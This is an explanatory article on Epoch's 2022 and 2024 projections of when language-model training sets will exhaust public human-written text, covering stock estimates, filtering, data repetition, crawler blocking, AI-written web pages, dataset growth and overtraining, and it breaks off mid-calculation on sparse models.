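# Epoch's projections of when human-generated training text will run out

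## What running out of text means, and the first forecast of 2022

Large language models learn by predicting text that people have written, most of it from the public web. Developers have improved the models largely by making them bigger and training them on more text, but the supply of text is finite. Epoch (now Epoch AI), a research institute that forecasts the course of AI, has twice estimated when demand will catch up with supply. In November 2022, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) projected that training sets would outgrow the world's high-quality text before 2026. In June 2024, the same six people replaced that date. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) projected that models would make full use of the usable public text between 2026 and 2032 (80% interval), with a median of 2028.

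Public human text here means text that people wrote and anyone can access on the web. It excludes private messages and the output of AI systems.

### Why bigger models need more text

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An English token averages about 0.8 of a word. A model stores what it learns in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic in a training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on less text or a smaller model on more. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, found that the best balance was about 20 tokens per parameter. Earlier models used far fewer. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about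 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

The rule ties data to compute in a simple way. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens needs compute of about $C = 6ND$. Put in $D = 20N$ and this becomes $C = 0.3D^2$, or

$$D = \sqrt{C/0.3}$$

The need for data therefore grows with the square root of compute, so a hundred times the compute requires ten times the text (and ten times the parameters). For a run of $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, the formula gives about 400 trillion tokens. Epoch's 2024 paper uses these two figures for the point at which the stock of text is fully used.

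In a 2022 post called "chinchilla's wild implications", the blogger nostalgebraist argued that the new rule meant training data would soon become the bottleneck for larger language models. The post is named after Chinchilla, the model that DeepMind built to follow that rule. Epoch's forecast took up the argument and tried to estimate when the bottleneck would arrive. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), a summary on Epoch's website, credits the post as background.

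### What full use is

Both forecasts estimate when the dataset of one training run will be as large as the stock of text, which Epoch calls full use or exhaustion. Dataset size counts distinct tokens, so a run that passes over the same trillion tokens four times still has a dataset of one trillion. The 2024 forecast uses an effective stock, which Epoch calculates by removing poor text and then multiplying what remains by the useful gain from repeated passes. The 2022 forecast made no allowance for repetition.

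"Exhaustion" is an unfortunate word for this, because text remains available after a model has been trained on it, both for later models and for competitors' models. Tamay Besiroglu, one of the six authors, compared the situation to a "literal gold rush" in an interview for O'Brien (2024), *The AI gold rush is hitting a 'bottleneck' that could spell disaster*, but gold can be mined only once. Only the size of the largest single dataset determines how close we are to full use, so a hundred models trained on ten trillion tokens each bring it no closer than one such model does.

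Full use would not by itself stop AI progress either. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, the post that accompanied the 2024 paper, points out that developers could keep adding parameters while the dataset stayed the same size, though the gains would eventually flatten out. They would lose the efficiency of growing the model and dataset together. Pablo Villalobos, the first author, told Live Science's *AI models could devour all of the internet's written knowledge by 2026* that he would expect "a relative stagnation in the field" if models used up the available data and there were no further advances in data efficiency. He and his coauthors do not expect that condition to hold.

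### How the 2022 forecast worked

Epoch projected one curve for the size of training sets and another for the stock of text, then looked for where they cross. Both curves were uncertain, so each crossing gave a range of dates.

The team drew two curves for demand. The first extended the historical growth of training sets, which Epoch had been tracking in a database of models. The team thought this curve was likely to mislead, because an abnormally large rise in compute over the previous decade had driven the growth. So they drew a second curve, which starts from Epoch's projections of future training compute and uses the rule above to calculate the compute-optimal dataset size for each year.

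For supply they estimated three separate stocks: high-quality text, low-quality text and images. High-quality text meant the kind of material that developers commonly used to train language models. Nobody had counted it directly, so Villalobos and colleagues started from three components that they could at least guess at, measured in words:

- Books came to between 0.62 and 1.8 trillion words. The estimate averages a count of 10 to 30 million e-books, at 100,000 words each, with a second figure from publishing rates. The appendix is frank about one of the inputs, a number of books published per year: "I don't trust this estimate."
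- Scientific papers came to between 0.6 and 1 trillion words, from up to 170 million papers at about 6,000 words each.
- Code came to between 0.32 and 4.2 trillion "words". GitHub held perhaps 21 to 65 terabytes, of which about a quarter was actual source code and the rest stored history.

These add up to between 1.5 and 7 trillion words. Epoch then assumed that books, papers and code make up 30 to 50% of a good dataset, as they did in the datasets of the time, and scaled the total up to match. Combining the extremes would give 3 to 23 trillion words. The paper's estimate is 9 trillion, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion, which is narrower because the components are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once. Nine trillion words is about 11 trillion tokens. Epoch assumed the stock would grow by 4% a year.

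The estimate depends on that last scaling step more than it seems to. The remaining 50 to 70% of a good dataset was mostly web text, but the estimate includes no measurement of how much good web text exists. That amount is calculated from the number of books, papers and code files, so a shortage of books would by construction imply a shortage of good web pages, however many there were. This assumption failed, and the date later moved mainly because carefully filtered web text turned out to work as well as curated collections, and because models can benefit from training on the same text several times.

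Low-quality text, which here means more or less everything else, was harder still. The team built five models of it:

1. Recorded speech: everything that people say or write, times the share that passes through a digital device. This gives 160,000 to 2.6 million words per person per year.
2. Internet users: world population, times the share online, times 10,000 to 100,000 words per user per year.
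3. Popular platforms: YouTube speech, tweets and blog posts, scaled up on the assumption that they make up 5 to 40% of the internet. This gives 8.9 to 110 trillion words a year.
4. Indexed websites: tens of billions of sites at 500 to 50,000 words each, or 10 trillion to 1,000 trillion words in total.
5. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages: 8.3 to 44 trillion new words a year.

The combined range spans three orders of magnitude because the five models measure different things. With eight billion people alive, recorded speech amounts to at least a thousand trillion words a year, including phone calls, text messages and video meetings that no developer could lawfully collect. Common Crawl includes only what one crawler happens to fetch. Averaging the two mixes uncertainty about the numbers with uncertainty about what should count as available text, and better measurement would reduce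 only the uncertainty about the numbers.

The estimate of how fast these stocks grow has a somewhat firmer basis. The team modelled growth by multiplying a rising population by an S-shaped curve for the share of people online. They tested this model on monthly Reddit submissions, and it fitted better than either curve alone.

### The dates, and how far the authors trusted them

Villalobos and colleagues give these medians, with 90% intervals in brackets:

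| Stock | Historical trend | Compute projection |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024.5 (2023.5 to 2025.7) | 2024.1 (2023.2 to 2025.3) |
| Low-quality text | 2032.4 (2028.4 to 2039.2) | 2040.5 (2034.6 to 2048.9) |
| Images | 2046 (2037 to 2062.8) | 2038.8 (2032 to 2049.8) |

Estimates of the stock of low-quality text span a factor of a thousand, but the projected dates for running out span only eleven to fourteen years, because demand multiplies from year to year. If training sets doubled annually, a stock ten times as large would last only 3.3 years longer. A forecast of this kind can therefore be roughly right despite very bad estimates of supply, as long as demand keeps growing. When growth slows, as it does for text in the compute projection, the same error in the stock shifts the date by more years.

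Compared with the other demand curve, the compute projection gives a slightly earlier date for high-quality text and a date eight years later for low-quality text. Presumably the compute curve starts higher, because existing models had been trained on less text than was optimal, and then climbs more slowly as growth in compute slows.

The paper and its summary state the results slightly differently. For low-quality text, the summary gives 2030 to 2050, while the paper's conclusion gives 2030 to 2040 for "language data", which cuts off much of the later interval in the paper's own table. For high-quality text, "before 2026" is the cautious end of the forecast, and both medians fall in 2024. Epoch AI later described the 2022 prediction as full use "by 2024". Anyone scoring the forecast first needs to choose one of these versions.

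Taken literally, the 2024 date was roughly right. That year, O'Brien reported, Meta said it had trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words, which is more than the forecast's estimate of 9 trillion words in existence. Passing that figure had very little effect because the estimate was too low.

Villalobos and colleagues did not expect the projected shortage to have much effect. They wrote that all their conclusions rest on "unrealistic assumptions", namely that trends in data use and production will continue and that there will be no major innovations in data efficiency. They treated their estimate of the image stock as a lower bound because they had spent less time on it. They also noted that unlabeled data had never been scarce before, so there were probably many easy ways to use less of it that nobody had yet had a reason to look for.

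Epoch estimated a chance of about 20% that a lack of training data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. This figure came from a poll of some Epoch team members rather than from the model. Epoch combined their answers using the geometric mean, an average that leans toward the low ones. The result is best read as a small group's informed guess. Still, it shows that Epoch took its table to mean that high-quality text would probably run out within two years, and that this would probably not matter a great deal. For comparison, the 2024 paper cites a 2023 estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that scaling had a 10% chance of stalling for lack of data.

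### How others quote the forecast

Much of this detail did not reach the public. The year 2026 is especially easy to misread because it is roughly the latest date for high-quality text in the first forecast and the earliest date for usable public text in the second. The Week's *All-powerful, ever-pervasive AI is running out of internet*, still online, gives the superseded forecast, in which high-quality text could run out "as soon as 2026". PBS's *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data could run out* (2024) uses nearly the same words in its headline, "as early as 2026", but means the near end of the revised range. Both versions of the paper share one preprint entry from 2022, so a citation can also give the new title with the old year.

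Others also kept citing the old date after Epoch had stopped believing it. Stanford's AI Index repeated it in April 2024, and headlines followed about text running out by the end of that year. But Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, told Quach (2024) in *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* that a revision was coming and that there would still be enough public text "five or six years from now".

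Coverage in 2026 mostly uses the newer range, but not always accurately. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, writes that high-quality public text could be exhausted "within six years", which gives only the far end of the range. In the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, 姚 (2026), in *大模型竞争进入下半场*, gives the full range but ties it to the current rate of consumption. The forecast actually depends on training sets continuing to grow. If they stayed at their current size, they would never use all the available text.

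Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites one set of projections that human text will run out between 2026 and 2032 "under certain assumptions". It also includes a stronger claim by leading AI researchers that good human text has already run out, a state known as "peak data". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, projects that the compute behind the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030 without hitting a hard limit in energy, chips or data. It also states that high-quality text is finite and that experts disagree on whether scarcity will force a change of approach.

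The Safety Report's technical supplement puts the high-quality text on the public internet at about 10 trillion tokens and says training sets are already approaching that limit. It does not cite Epoch's paper for this figure, which is close to Epoch's 2022 estimate of the stock but about a thirtieth of the effective stock in the 2024 revision. The limit is also hard to reconcile with the projected 125-fold increase in compute, which would require about eleven times as much data under the compute-optimal rule. The supplement suggests that images, video and synthetic data could fill the gap. If Epoch's 2024 estimate is right, the gap is much smaller than the supplement's figure implies.

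## How much usable public text there is

Epoch's revised estimate starts with the number of web pages that Google can search. Google does not publish this number, so Villalobos and colleagues inferred it from search results, using a method that van den Bosch and colleagues published in 2016.

### Counting pages by searching for words

Epoch estimated the number of pages in Google's index from word frequencies. It measured how often 100 "pivot words", ranging from common to rare, occur in a large collection of cleaned English web pages, then compared those frequencies with the number of results Google reports for each word. If a word appeared on one page in a thousand and Google reported 250 million results for it, the index would hold about 250 billion pages. Each word gives a noisy estimate, and the median was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval of 100 to 1,200 billion.

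The rest is multiplication. A page has about 7,000 bytes of text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

$$\frac{250 \times 10^{9} \times 7{,}000}{4} \approx 440 \text{ trillion tokens}$$

When the team varied the inputs within their uncertainty, the median was somewhat higher, at 510 trillion tokens, with a range of 130 to 2,100 trillion.

Common Crawl, the public web archive, provides a lower bound for this figure because anyone can download it. It holds pages from 75 billion distinct addresses, containing about 130 trillion tokens. The whole web, including pages that search engines never reach, contains an estimated 3,100 trillion tokens. To get this estimate, Epoch took the text that internet users produce in a year and scaled it by the number of people online in each year so far.

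One weakness of the search method is that Google reports about twice as many results through its programming interface, which Epoch used, as on its ordinary search page. Using the search page would have roughly halved the estimate. Changes in vocabulary matter much less, since using word frequencies from different years between 2013 and 2021 changed the result by under 10%.

Language is a bigger problem, because about 45% of the pages in Common Crawl are in English, but one observatory of online languages puts the English share of the web at around 20%. If the observatory is right, the web could be 2.25 times as large as Epoch estimated. All of the extra text would be in other languages, though, and Epoch's estimate pools all languages. Developers of models for most languages ran short of text long ago. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) point out in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language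 Models* that the supply for those languages is several orders of magnitude smaller than what a large model needs.

### How much of it is worth training on

A lot of the web is spam, menus and copies of other pages. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) tested how good a training set they could make from web text by filtering alone. They removed adult sites, non-English pages, repetitive or garbled pages and near-duplicates from Common Crawl, which left about five trillion tokens. In the team's tests, models trained only on this web text beat models trained on The Pile, a well-known curated collection, and matched GPT-3.

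The filters removed nearly 90% of the documents. About half of all the documents were removed only because they were not in English, so the 90% figure doesn't measure how much of the web is bad. Roughly a quarter of the English pages passed the filters.

Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *When Less is More*, further pruned text that had already passed the usual filters. They ranked it by perplexity, a measure of how badly another language model predicts it, and trained small models, of up to 1.5 billion parameters, on parts of the ranking. Keeping only the middle half improved results by about 1% over using everything, and keeping the middle 30% did nearly as well.

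Epoch concludes from these two papers that 10 to 40% of raw web text is usable. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears. Marion and colleagues used a random sample of about 20% of one Common Crawl snapshot to save on computing costs, but a note in Epoch's paper treats that 20% as what remained after filtering. The range is still plausible, since Penedo's filters alone leave about 25% of English text, and pruning that to the best 30 to 50% would leave roughly 7 to 12%.

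There is no accepted measure of text quality, so "usable" means whatever passes the filters that developers currently prefer. Developers with plenty of text can filter strictly, but those running short will let more in, because adding more text usually helps more than selecting it better. Epoch notes that the pruning in Marion's experiments helped less than tripling the dataset would have. The usable share should therefore rise somewhat as developers get close to using all the available text, and a fixed 10 to 40% doesn't account for this.

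### What repetition adds

Developers can also train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models to measure how much this repetition helps. In their clearest comparison, one model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained once on 178 billion distinct tokens, and another of the same size was trained four times on 44 billion. The second model's loss (its prediction error on unseen text) was only 0.5% higher.

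They fitted a formula to the results. If a model makes $R$ further passes over $U$ distinct tokens after the first, the training is worth as much as a single pass over

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right), \qquad R^{*} \approx 15$$

fresh tokens. Four passes are therefore worth about 3.7 times the original text, which is nearly as good as new. Sixteen passes are worth about 10.5 times, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times.

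Epoch multiplies the filtered stock by 3 to 5, which corresponds to roughly three to six passes. This is cautious, because sixteen passes would extend the stock much further, though a developer would waste about a third of the computing. However, the experiments used models of up to 9 billion parameters, and it is uncertain whether the formula holds for the largest models, which are far bigger. Penedo and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Hernandez and colleagues that repetition does more harm as models grow, so that even a few duplicates could hurt a model with 175 billion parameters. Muennighoff's team repeated the entire dataset evenly, which is probably less harmful than repeating only some documents.

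Taking the geometric midpoint of each range gives the effective stock:

$$510 \text{ trillion} \times 0.2 \times 3.9 \approx 400 \text{ trillion tokens}$$

The 2024 paper by Villalobos and colleagues plots a stock of 400 trillion tokens, while the summary they published with it gives 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. Both figures are well inside that interval, and the difference between them equals about four months of growth in demand.

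### Why the estimate rose so much

In Epoch's summary, including filtered web text multiplies the 2022 figure of about 10 trillion tokens by 5, and repeating data multiplies it by another 2 to 5.

Together, these factors turn 10 trillion tokens into 100 to 250 trillion, which is still less than 300 trillion. The paper's own inputs imply that web text accounts for more of the increase, since 20% of 510 trillion is about 100 trillion tokens before any repetition, or ten times the old figure.

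The change also explains why training text didn't run out when Llama 3's training set passed the old estimate, about when Epoch had predicted. Epoch correctly predicted how fast training sets would grow but misjudged which text would count as good enough. There were already signs of this in 2023, when the company Together.ai released an open dataset of 30 trillion tokens. That was nearly three times Epoch's old estimate of all high-quality text, though the dataset's size doesn't prove its quality.

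The 2024 estimate could fail the same way. It is a much better count of the web, but its conversion from raw to usable text still reflects 2023 filters and training methods.

### Which errors matter

As in the 2022 forecast, fast-growing demand limits how far an error in the stock can move the date. Epoch now projects that training sets will grow about 2.4-fold a year, so if the true stock is $k$ times the estimate, full use moves by

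$$\Delta t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln 2.4} \text{ years}$$

Doubling the stock buys only about ten months. The same formula shows how much each input can move the date between the ends of its range:

| Input | Range | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text in Google's index | 130 to 2,100 trillion tokens | 3.2 years |
| Share that survives filtering | 10 to 40% | 1.6 years |
| English share of the web | 45% or 20% | 0.9 years |
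| Gain from repeated passes | 3 to 5 times | 0.6 years |
| Growth of the web over four years | 0 to 10% a year | 0.4 years |

The size of the index matters most, and it is also the input that Google could settle by publishing a number.

Growth of the web hardly matters to the projections because it is far slower than growth in demand for training text, which more than doubles each year. Google's index has fluctuated over the past decade without a clear trend, even though the number of internet users grows by about 1.8% a year and Wikipedia by 2.6%. Villalobos and colleagues suggest several explanations. Between 2 and 16% of links die each year, which may cancel out much of the new material. Google may also be holding its index to a fixed size, or most of the growth may be in countries that both Google and Common Crawl cover poorly. Epoch settled on growth of 0 to 10% a year. *Training Optimal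 Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) cites Common Crawl's statistics as evidence of roughly linear growth in web data.

### Text outside the estimate

The estimate leaves out everything that people write in private or behind a login. Epoch made rough guesses at how much there is. For social media, the team estimated the text on four platforms and divided each figure by the platform's share of web traffic:

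| Platform | Tokens on the platform | Implied total for all such sites |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100 trillion | 3,000 trillion |
| Twitter | 17 trillion | 1,370 trillion |
| Instagram | 8 trillion | 580 trillion |
| Reddit (public, included as a check) | 0.6 trillion | 140 trillion |

The geometric mean of the four estimates is 760 trillion tokens, but they differ by a factor of about 20, so traffic is a poor guide to how much text a site holds. The Reddit row also uses 75 billion tokens a year, although the posting rates in the paper give about 5 billion.

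Instant messages come to more than a thousand trillion tokens. The paper mistakenly converts an average message of 5.66 words into 4.5 tokens, when at 0.8 words per token it should be about 7. The correct figure for Meta's apps is therefore about 260 trillion tokens a year, rather than 165 trillion. Email adds 625 trillion if one message in ten is original, but that figure covers only one year, while the paper compares it with the total stock of social media text.

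Epoch estimates that social media and messages could bring the total to about 3,000 trillion tokens and delay running out by only about a year and a half. Even if private text doubled that total, it would add less than another ten months.

Epoch also thinks developers are unlikely to use most non-public text. Training on private messages would gravely violate privacy and face legal challenges. The text is probably lower in quality than ordinary web pages. It is also split among competing companies, so no single training run could use all of it, and the forecast is about single runs. This last reason is weaker for a company that owns a platform. Meta could in principle train on Facebook's 100 trillion tokens without asking a competitor. After Epoch's usual adjustments, that would add about 80 trillion tokens to the effective stock and delay the date it runs out by two to three months.

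Books that nobody has digitised would add even less. The appendix to the 2022 forecast cites a count of 48.5 million print books on Amazon. At 100,000 words each, they come to about 6 trillion tokens. Even if all of them were new to developers and good enough to repeat four times, they would add only about 6% to the effective stock, so the case for scanning books rests on their quality.

### Websites that refuse crawlers

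Since 2023 many website owners have tried to keep their text out of training sets. They usually use robots.txt, a file that states which parts of a site crawlers (programs that collect web pages) may visit. The file has no legal force of its own, and crawlers can ignore it.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited 14,000 web domains behind three widely used training datasets. It counted a token as restricted if its site fully blocked the crawler of at least one of several organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Common Crawl. The restricted share of tokens rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to 5 to 7% by April 2024, when it was 20 to 33% among the largest and best-maintained sites. For news sites, the share rose from 3% to nearly 45%. These figures overstate the loss to most individual developers. In one dataset's top sites, restrictions on OpenAI covered about 26%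 of tokens, compared with 10% for Google's AI crawler and 4% for Meta.

Terms of service restrict much more text. Longpre and colleagues found that 45 to 55% of all tokens were covered by terms that restrict data use in some way. Most crawlers don't read these terms, though site owners might be able to enforce them in court.

Blocking has continued to spread. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that in August and September 2025, 10.6% of the top million websites fully blocked OpenAI's crawler and 9.5% blocked Common Crawl's. Among the top thousand sites, 25.2% blocked OpenAI's. In September 2026, Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* reported that nearly 40% of top sites were closed to AI crawlers that obey robots.txt. Zyte sells web-scraping tools, and its count may not be comparable with the earlier ones.

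Site owners have a commercial reason to block AI crawlers. Cloudflare, a company that carries over 16% of internet traffic, found in 2025 that Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor it sent back, while OpenAI's fetched 1,700. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites these figures, along with Cloudflare's decision in July 2025 to block AI crawlers by default. *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (Rijo, 2026) reported in August 2026 that sites funded by advertising now refuse AI training unless their owners choose otherwise. A month later, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced controls that let a site refuse training and still appear in search, under a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft. Fear of disappearing from search results had been a good reason not to block, so refusals will probably become more common.

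If developers lost 7% of all tokens, they would use up the stock about one month sooner. If they also had to obey every restrictive term of service, they would lose about half of all tokens and use up the stock ten months sooner. Blocking also has little effect on text that developers have already collected, and Common Crawl's archive goes back to 2008.

Blocking AI crawlers probably harms the quality of the available text more than the quantity. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that about 75% of the news publishers in its sample had blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point, while under 10% of top retailers block AI crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that reputable news sites kept adding to their lists of banned crawlers between 2023 and 2025, while misinformation sites mostly did not. A developer who respects robots.txt will therefore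 collect less journalism and relatively more shopping pages and misinformation.

### Pages written by AI

Epoch's stock includes only text written by people, which excludes a growing part of the web. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI-text detector on 490,000 English pages that Common Crawl collected between January 2021 and July 2026. In the latest crawl, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Among pages published since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the share was 35%.

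The 35% is less reliable than the 10% because only 10 to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and the Pew Research Center, which ran the study, cautions that these pages are not a random sample of the web. But Dolezal and colleagues also found AI text on 35% of newly published websites, using different data. Both studies count text that people wrote with help from AI, so the share of purely machine-written pages is lower. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT existed, most of which must be false positives.

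Removing 10% of the stock would bring full use forward by only about six weeks. Slower growth in human text would also bring it forward only slightly. If the web grows by 10% a year and a third of that growth is AI text, human text grows by about 7% a year, a difference of less than two months over four years.

Separating human text from AI text is harder. Pew compared its detector with a commercial one from the same developer, and the two gave different results on about 4% of pages. That is a high rate, since only about 10% of pages show signs of AI. A developer who wants only human text would have to mistakenly discard some of it or let some AI text through. The problem is smallest on .edu and .gov sites, where only about 1% of pages show signs of AI, compared with more than 9% on .com sites.

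## How fast training sets grow, and what overtraining does to the date

The forecast depends on demand as well as supply. Villalobos and colleagues drew the same two kinds of demand curve as in 2022, but this time they combined them into one.

To estimate past growth, Epoch took about 80 language models from papers published between 2010 and 2024 and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of dataset size over time. The slope was 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, so datasets grew about 2.4-fold a year (95% interval: 1.9 to 3). The largest datasets at the time held 10 to 15 trillion tokens. If that growth continued, the largest would exceed 1,000 trillion tokens by the end of the decade.

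Even unlimited text would not keep that line going forever, because developers also have to pay for the computing. The second curve therefore starts from an earlier Epoch forecast of the largest training run in each future year, $C(y)$, and applies the compute-optimal rule:

$$D(y) = \sqrt{\frac{20}{6}\,C(y)}$$

This is the earlier formula with the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter written out. The resulting curve follows the historical one closely until about 2030 and then flattens.

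For the final projection, the team averaged the two probability distributions with equal weight, treating each curve as equally likely to be right. The historical trend is simpler, but it seems to require more compute than anyone is likely to have.

### Checking the crossing date

Simple arithmetic reproduces the median of 2028. A dataset that grows 2.4-fold a year takes $\ln 40/\ln 2.4 \approx 4.2$ years to reach the effective stock of 400 trillion tokens if it starts at 10 trillion, and about 3.75 years if it starts at 15 trillion.

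Projecting from compute gives the same year. Epoch AI now estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020. The largest known training run, for Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI, used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Using the full stock of human-generated text would require $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, a hundred times more, which takes 2.9 years of growth at that pace. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so training runs would reach that level in the spring of 2028. The two projections agree because the amount of data needed grows with the square root of compute, so 5-fold annual growth in compute means about 2.2-fold annual growth in data.

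The projected date depends heavily on the growth rate. Epoch's 2022 forecast used a historical trend in which datasets doubled every 15.8 months, or grew about 1.7-fold a year. At that rate, starting from 10 trillion tokens in early 2024, training sets would use the full stock of text in 2031. Epoch now gives a rate of 3.7-fold a year for language datasets, which would bring the date forward to before the end of 2026. That looks too fast for the largest datasets, which grew about 2.5-fold a year in Epoch's database between GPT-3 in May 2020 and Alibaba's Qwen3 in April 2025.

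Growth in training compute may also slow. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest training runs grew only that fast, they would reach $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP in mid-2030.

In *Slowdown After 2028*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov (2025) expects a sharper slowdown once developers can no longer raise their budgets. Nesov estimates that a training system able to reach $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP would cost about $140 billion in 2028. After that, compute would grow only about 1.4-fold a year, as chips get cheaper. The compute-optimal dataset would then take four years to double, so a twofold error in the stock would move the date by four years instead of ten months. If developers haven't fully used the stock by about 2029, the date when they will becomes much harder to predict.

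### Overtraining

This assumes compute-optimal training, which gives the best model for a fixed training budget. But developers also pay to run their models, and generating each token takes about two operations per parameter. Smaller models therefore cost less to run, so developers often overtrain, which means training a smaller model on more text than is compute-optimal.

A model overtrained $k$-fold has $k$ times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter. It doesn't need $k$ times the data. Training compute depends on the product of model size and data, so at equal compute the developer uses $\sqrt{k}$ times as much data on a model $\sqrt{k}$ times smaller:

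$$D = \sqrt{k}\,\sqrt{\frac{20}{6}\,C}$$

Overtraining by 5x thus takes 2.2 times the data, and 100x takes ten times.

Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 per parameter, which is about 11x overtraining. The 8-billion-parameter version had nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, or 94x, but its dataset was no larger. Overtraining therefore brings forward the date when human-generated text is fully used only when it happens in the very largest runs, not in small models.

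If developers overtrain their largest models $k$-fold, they reach full use of the text stock with $k$ times less compute. With compute growing 5-fold a year, 5x overtraining brings the date forward by one year and 100x by 2.9 years. These shifts match Epoch AI's published dates of 2027 for 5x and 2025 for 100x. At 100x, a training run of only $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, less than Grok 4 used, would need about 300 trillion tokens.

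### How much overtraining would pay

To find out which of these cases is realistic, Villalobos and colleagues built a small model of a developer who wants to maximise profit. The developer chooses the number of parameters $N$, the dataset size $D$ and the price per generated token $P$ so as to maximise

$$I(P - 2N) - 6ND$$

within a total compute budget

$$6ND + 2NI = C_0$$

and with customers buying

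$$I = I_0\,L^{-r}P^{-h}$$

tokens. The first expression is income from sales minus the cost of running the model ($2N$ per token) and of training it ($6ND$). The model measures prices and costs in the same units. $L$ is the reducible loss, the part of the model's prediction error that more parameters or more data could remove.

The result depends on how customers respond to quality and price. Demand rises by about $r$% if the loss falls by 1%, and falls by about $h$% if the price rises by 1%. At $h = 1$, customers spend the same total whatever the price, and above 1 they spend more when the price drops. The paper uses only values of $h$ above 1 and requires $r$ to be at least about 7. The loss of a compute-optimal model falls roughly as $C^{-0.15}$, where $C$ is training compute, so with a lower $r$, better models would not attract enough extra demand to make larger training runs more profitable.

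A high $h$ makes small models attractive. If the developer always charges the same percentage above running costs, income after running costs at a given quality is proportional to $N^{1-h}$. Halving the model's size, $N$, then raises that income by 7% at $h = 1.1$ but doubles it at $h = 2$.

The paper gives three solutions:

| Response to quality, $r$ | Response to price, $h$ | Most profitable training |
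|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.1 | Close to compute-optimal |
| 7 | 2 | About 5x overtraining |
| 10 | 2.4 | Overtraining that rises with compute, about 100x at $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP |

These values of $r$ and $h$ are exploratory and not estimated from sales, so the table can't show which row is true. The model also leaves out the cost of gathering data. This is a serious omission here, because text should get more expensive as it gets scarce, which would make overtraining less attractive just as the stock ran low.

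Villalobos and colleagues call 5x a reasonable choice but keep compute-optimal training as their base case because they care most about the most capable models, and compute-optimal training gives the most capability for a given amount of compute. Developers also tend to overtrain small models much more heavily than their largest ones, because overtraining a large model takes so much compute. Llama 3.1, released in July 2024 with 405 billion parameters, fits this pattern at about 40 tokens per parameter, or 2x. The third solution in the table would have required about 110 trillion tokens for a run of that size, while Meta used 16 trillion.

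### Growing the model without more text

Once text runs short, developers could do the opposite and undertrain, by making models larger while the dataset stays the same. The loss formula shows how far this can go:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

Adding parameters shrinks the first term but not the second. In a compute-optimal model the two terms are about equal, because the exponents $a$ and $b$ are nearly the same, so even an infinitely large model would only halve the reducible loss. Halving it by ordinary scaling, with loss falling as $C^{-0.15}$, takes $2^{1/0.15} \approx 100$ times the compute. Epoch therefore estimates that undertraining can gain at most the equivalent of about two orders of magnitude of ordinary compute scaling.

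No real model would gain quite that much. With $a$ at about 0.35, multiplying the parameters by 100 cuts the first term to one fifth, which leaves 60% of the reducible loss. That gain is equivalent to about 30 times the compute but requires 100 times. Villalobos and colleagues assumed a fixed dataset of 300 trillion tokens and found that undertraining could sustain 3 to 6 more years of slowing progress before a plateau. These models would also be extremely expensive to run, which is why developers overtrain.

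### Sparse models may need more text

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Most of the large models that developers now describe publicly are sparse. A sparse model, also known as a mixture of experts, contains many small subnetworks and uses only a few of them for each token. For example, V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Training compute depends on the active parameters, so developers can make the whole model much larger with little extra compute.

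Nesov argues that this change brings the data limit much closer. The argument relies on measurements from *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025), which compared models at different levels of sparsity. By Nesov's reading, a compute-optimal model that activates one eighth of its parameters needs about 3 times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, and one that activates 1 in 32 needs about 6 times as many. Nesov starts from 40 tokens per parameter, the optimum that Meta measured for its largest Llama 3 model, and gets 240 for the sparser design. The data needed is then

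$$D = \sqrt{\frac{240}{6} \times 4 \times 10^{27}} = 400 \text{ trillion tokens}$$

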